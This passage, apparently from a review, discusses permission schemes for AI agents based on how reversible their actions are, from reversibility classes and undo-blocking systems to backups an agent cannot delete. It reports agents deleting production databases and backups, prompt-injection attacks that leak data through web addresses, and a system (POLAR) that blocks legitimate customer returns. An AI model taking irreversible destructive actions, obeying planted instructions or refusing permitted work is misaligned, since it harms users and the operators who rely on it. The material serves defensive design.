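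The main objection is that no people took part. A program answered the prompts, choosing "allow" and "don't ask again" whenever it could. The researchers counted only interactions that the agent needed to continue, which leaves out the final review. A tired user could commit every change without reading it, as tired users do when approving prompts, and the damage in three of the 11 tasks would then reach the real files. If reviewers caught such damage as often as participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed hidden bugs (39% of the time), they would still miss it in about two of those three tasks.

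YoloFS also holds back only changes to files. An email, or an edit to a database on another machine, takes effect immediately.

### Permissions based on reversibility

Instead of holding everything back, an operator can sort actions by how far someone could reverse them. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes, each with a default permission:

| Class | What recovery takes | Default permission |
|---|---|---|
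| R0: no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1: restorable | Writing back a full record of the earlier state before any outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2: compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3: hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
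| R4: irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

A person can still authorise an R4 action. If an action has several effects, the one that is hardest to reverse determines its class. An unclassified tool counts as R4 unless a trusted label from its maker supports a lower class. The released software is simpler than the scale, in that it prompts the user about R2 to R4 actions and leaves R0 and R1 to the agent's existing settings.

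The scale also lets an operator move an action down to R1 by declaring what the software will save, how to restore it and how long the copy will last. The software must confirm that it has the copy before the agent acts. In the file tests, when no copy was available, the edit went back to R4 and didn't run. In *Parallax*, too, the snapshot comes before the action, for database writes as well as files. A saved copy can't lower the class of an action that reveals information to outsiders.

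Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two public test suites to see when these rules would have made an agent stop and ask. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. In 949 runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent read, and the other 1,209 were benign. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those successes to a particular action.

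| Rule | Attack actions that would need approval (of 29) | Approval points in benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web pages treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard is an extra rule against leaks. Once the agent has read any data, every later action that could send data out counts as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes opening a web page, because an agent can leak data through the address it requests. All 11 additional attack actions depend on treating web pages this way, and without it the classes did no better than asking about every write.

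The classes wouldn't solve approval fatigue either. They would have required about 1.6 approvals per benign run, slightly more than the simple rule. Only 119 of the 770 benign runs in which the agent had succeeded would have needed no approval.

Adding saved copies removed one of the 1,904 approval points. The simulation allowed copies only for additions to private files, and the benign runs contained only one such addition. Coding agents edit private files often, so copies would probably remove far more approval points for them. The result suggests that undo may justify very few of the permissions people want to grant to agents that deal with customers.

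The replay shows only when the software would have prompted for approval, so we don't know how people would have responded. If they approved the 29 attack actions at the same rate as Claude Code's users approve ordinary prompts (97%), they would stop about one. They might be more careful with a prompt that names an unfamiliar recipient.

The rules also depend on accurate labels. The researchers drew 150 tools from their registry for review, and Sufi rated 148 of them. He agreed with the draft label for 75 (50.7%), and rated 67 as harder to reverse and six as easier. He approved most of an AI's suggestions in batches, so the 50.7% doesn't measure accuracy. But the same team reached different answers on about half the tools, so an operator should check a downloaded list before using it to grant permissions.

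Tool makers' labels can't replace the registry. Makers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but they have no label for effects that someone could compensate for at a known cost. Among 481 tools with usable labels, following the labels would have let 20 run without the approval that the registry requires, and would have required approval for 41 that don't need it under the registry.

### Refusing actions that have no known undo

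The system in *POLAR* blocks a poorly reversible action without asking anyone. An expert first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR searches these notes for a series of steps that would undo the change, and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a refund with a cancellation fee scores less, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The whole series gets the score of its weakest step:

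score = min(step 1, step 2, …)

Three steps that score 1, 0.86 and 0 therefore give 0. POLAR blocks anything below 0.80.

The researchers tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The largest gains were at the airline, where the four weaker models' scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores usually fell at the retailer, where gpt-oss-120B dropped from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there, though customers may well have wanted them.

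Even the airline results don't show that searching for an undo helped. With one model, the researchers also tried a version that had almost no undo steps to find and so blocked nearly every change. That version raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Weak models may simply do less damage when they can't change much.

POLAR never carried out the undo steps it found, and doing so wouldn't have raised its score on the test. *Always-On Agents* notes that τ-bench, an earlier version of the same test, checks whether an action was correct but not whether someone could undo a wrong one. The retail results suggest that low reversibility is a better reason to ask than to refuse, since accepting returns is part of a customer service agent's job.

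*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system that responds to computer attacks and takes only reversible measures on its own, such as isolating an email or cutting off a login session. It needs a person's authorisation to erase data. With each action it proposes, the agent must also supply a reversal script that an analyst can run with one click. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly proposes that every tool with a reversible effect have a named compensating action. An automatic safety system could then trigger the reversal without waiting for a person.

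A specified undo action may still fail. For example, a merge of two customer records can't be fully reversed if nobody recorded which orders belonged to which customer. Sentinel-RL already tries each containment measure on a simulated copy of the network. A successful test of the reversal script on that copy would be better evidence that it works than the script's existence.

### Backups out of the agent's reach

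*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), gives the most detailed first-hand account of improving backups after an accident. Grigorev let Claude Code run Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems from a written description. The agent's last command deleted a live course database and its automatic backups. Amazon's staff found a copy that he couldn't see, and restoring it took 24 hours.

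He says he relied too much on the agent and adds, "I also over-relied on backups that I assumed existed." He had never fully tested a restore. Of the public cases, this one comes closest to risk compensation. However, he let the agent run the command because its reason for using Terraform sounded logical, and he doesn't say the backups were a reason.

He now keeps additional backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, about an hour after the regular backup, a program builds a new database from it and checks that a simple query works. He has also turned on deletion protection, though someone can still remove it with a command. Even with tested backups, he no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews every plan and runs any destructive command himself.

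A backup that Terraform doesn't manage is still vulnerable if the agent holds a password that can delete it. Storing the backup under a separate account whose password the agent never sees is safer. In the earlier cost model, one mistake in twenty also destroyed the backup, and an unreviewed change cost $28.32 on average. If the agent couldn't destroy the backup, that cost would fall to about $3.50, which is less than the $10.66 that a reviewed change costs with a vulnerable backup.

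This separation is also easy to test. The owner can make a spare backup and try to delete it with the agent's password, by every route the agent could use. The test should include deleting whatever contains the backup, because PocketOS lost access to its backups when an agent deleted the disk that held them.

Proving that restores work takes much longer. One successful restore shows that recovery is possible, but not that it is reliable. To be 95% confident that restores succeed at least 98.9% of the time, the owner would need about 271 successes in a row, or nine months of nightly tests. Those results would apply only to the kind of damage she tested. A check that only counts customers would pass even if the agent had given every customer the same email address.

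A restore drill also has to cause the damage the way an agent would. Before the PocketOS accident, a Railway customer who tested recovery by deleting a disk in the dashboard would have seen it work, but the test would not have shown whether recovery worked after the command that PocketOS's agent later used. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum about a disk deleted eleven days before the accident, an employee points to the same gap.

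### Widening access in stages

Six government security agencies from five countries recommend increasing an agent's access in phases and using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw it. Their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, also recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval before an agent deletes critical records. The operator or designer, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

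The agencies advise organisations to give agents as little access as possible and to test procedures for recovering from a compromised agent, but they set no specific rule on separate backup passwords or restore drills. They also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, which arguably rules out a live customer database. This advice is expert judgement, and the agencies cite no measurements of how much each precaution helps.

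Successful tests can themselves create overconfidence, so each test should unlock only the kind of action it covered.

### A policy for the customer database

The owner of the twelve-person company could apply these rules to her tidying job as follows. The budget and time limits are invented.

| Action | What must be in place first | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Search for duplicate customers | A password that can only read | Act alone |
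| Standardise a phone number | A saved copy of the old number, and an undo that leaves later edits alone | Act, then notify |
| Merge two customers | A saved copy of both records and of who placed each order | Prepare the merge, but leave it to the owner to accept |
| Mark an unused account for removal | The customer can still log in, and no email goes out | Act, then notify |
| Erase a marked account | A 30-day wait | Ask |
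| Give a customer a credit | A limit of $20 per customer and $100 a day | Act within the budget |
| Email customers | A preview of the message and the list of recipients | Ask every time |
| Restore the database | A trial restore into a separate copy | Ask every time |
| Delete a backup or a log | A password that can't do it | Never |

The original request to remove unused accounts has become two actions. The agent can mark an account for deletion on its own, because marking is easy to reverse. Erasing the account requires approval because it isn't easy to reverse, and it happens only after the owner has had a month to notice a mistake. Restoring the database also requires approval, because a restore can delete orders that arrived after the damage.

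Merging is the hardest case. Customers may place orders while the merges wait for the owner's approval, so the software should leave out any pair of records that has changed in the meantime. The owner also has to review the proposed merges. If the agent proposes 200 and ten are wrong, checking 30 at random gives her an 81% chance of finding at least one bad merge. If she finds one, she should reject the whole batch.

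She might still accept the batch without looking, which is also the weakness of YoloFS. The software could block the commit until she has opened the 30 records, but it can't make her read them. It could also plant an obviously wrong merge among them and reject the batch if she misses it. Nobody has tested this with agents, and an owner who knows about the planted error might stop looking once she has found it.

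Before the agent changes real phone numbers, the owner should run a drill on a copy of the database. She uses the agent's password to change 50 numbers to wrong ones. A colleague then corrects one of the 50 and adds a new order. The undo passes if it restores the other 49 numbers and leaves the correction and the order alone. Merging customer records needs its own drill, because the phone number drill doesn't test whether the software can separate two merged customers.

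The permission should lapse if a recovery drill fails, if the last drill is more than a month old, or if the database or its hosting plan changes. The software should enforce this automatically, because an owner who feels safe is unlikely to check the date of her last drill.

If setting all this up takes 20 hours and saves her half an hour of reviewing per run, she needs 40 runs to get that time back. For a monthly tidy-up, that is more than three years, so she might as well keep reading the prompts. She should still keep a backup that the agent can't delete, and test it, since people and faulty disks destroy data too.
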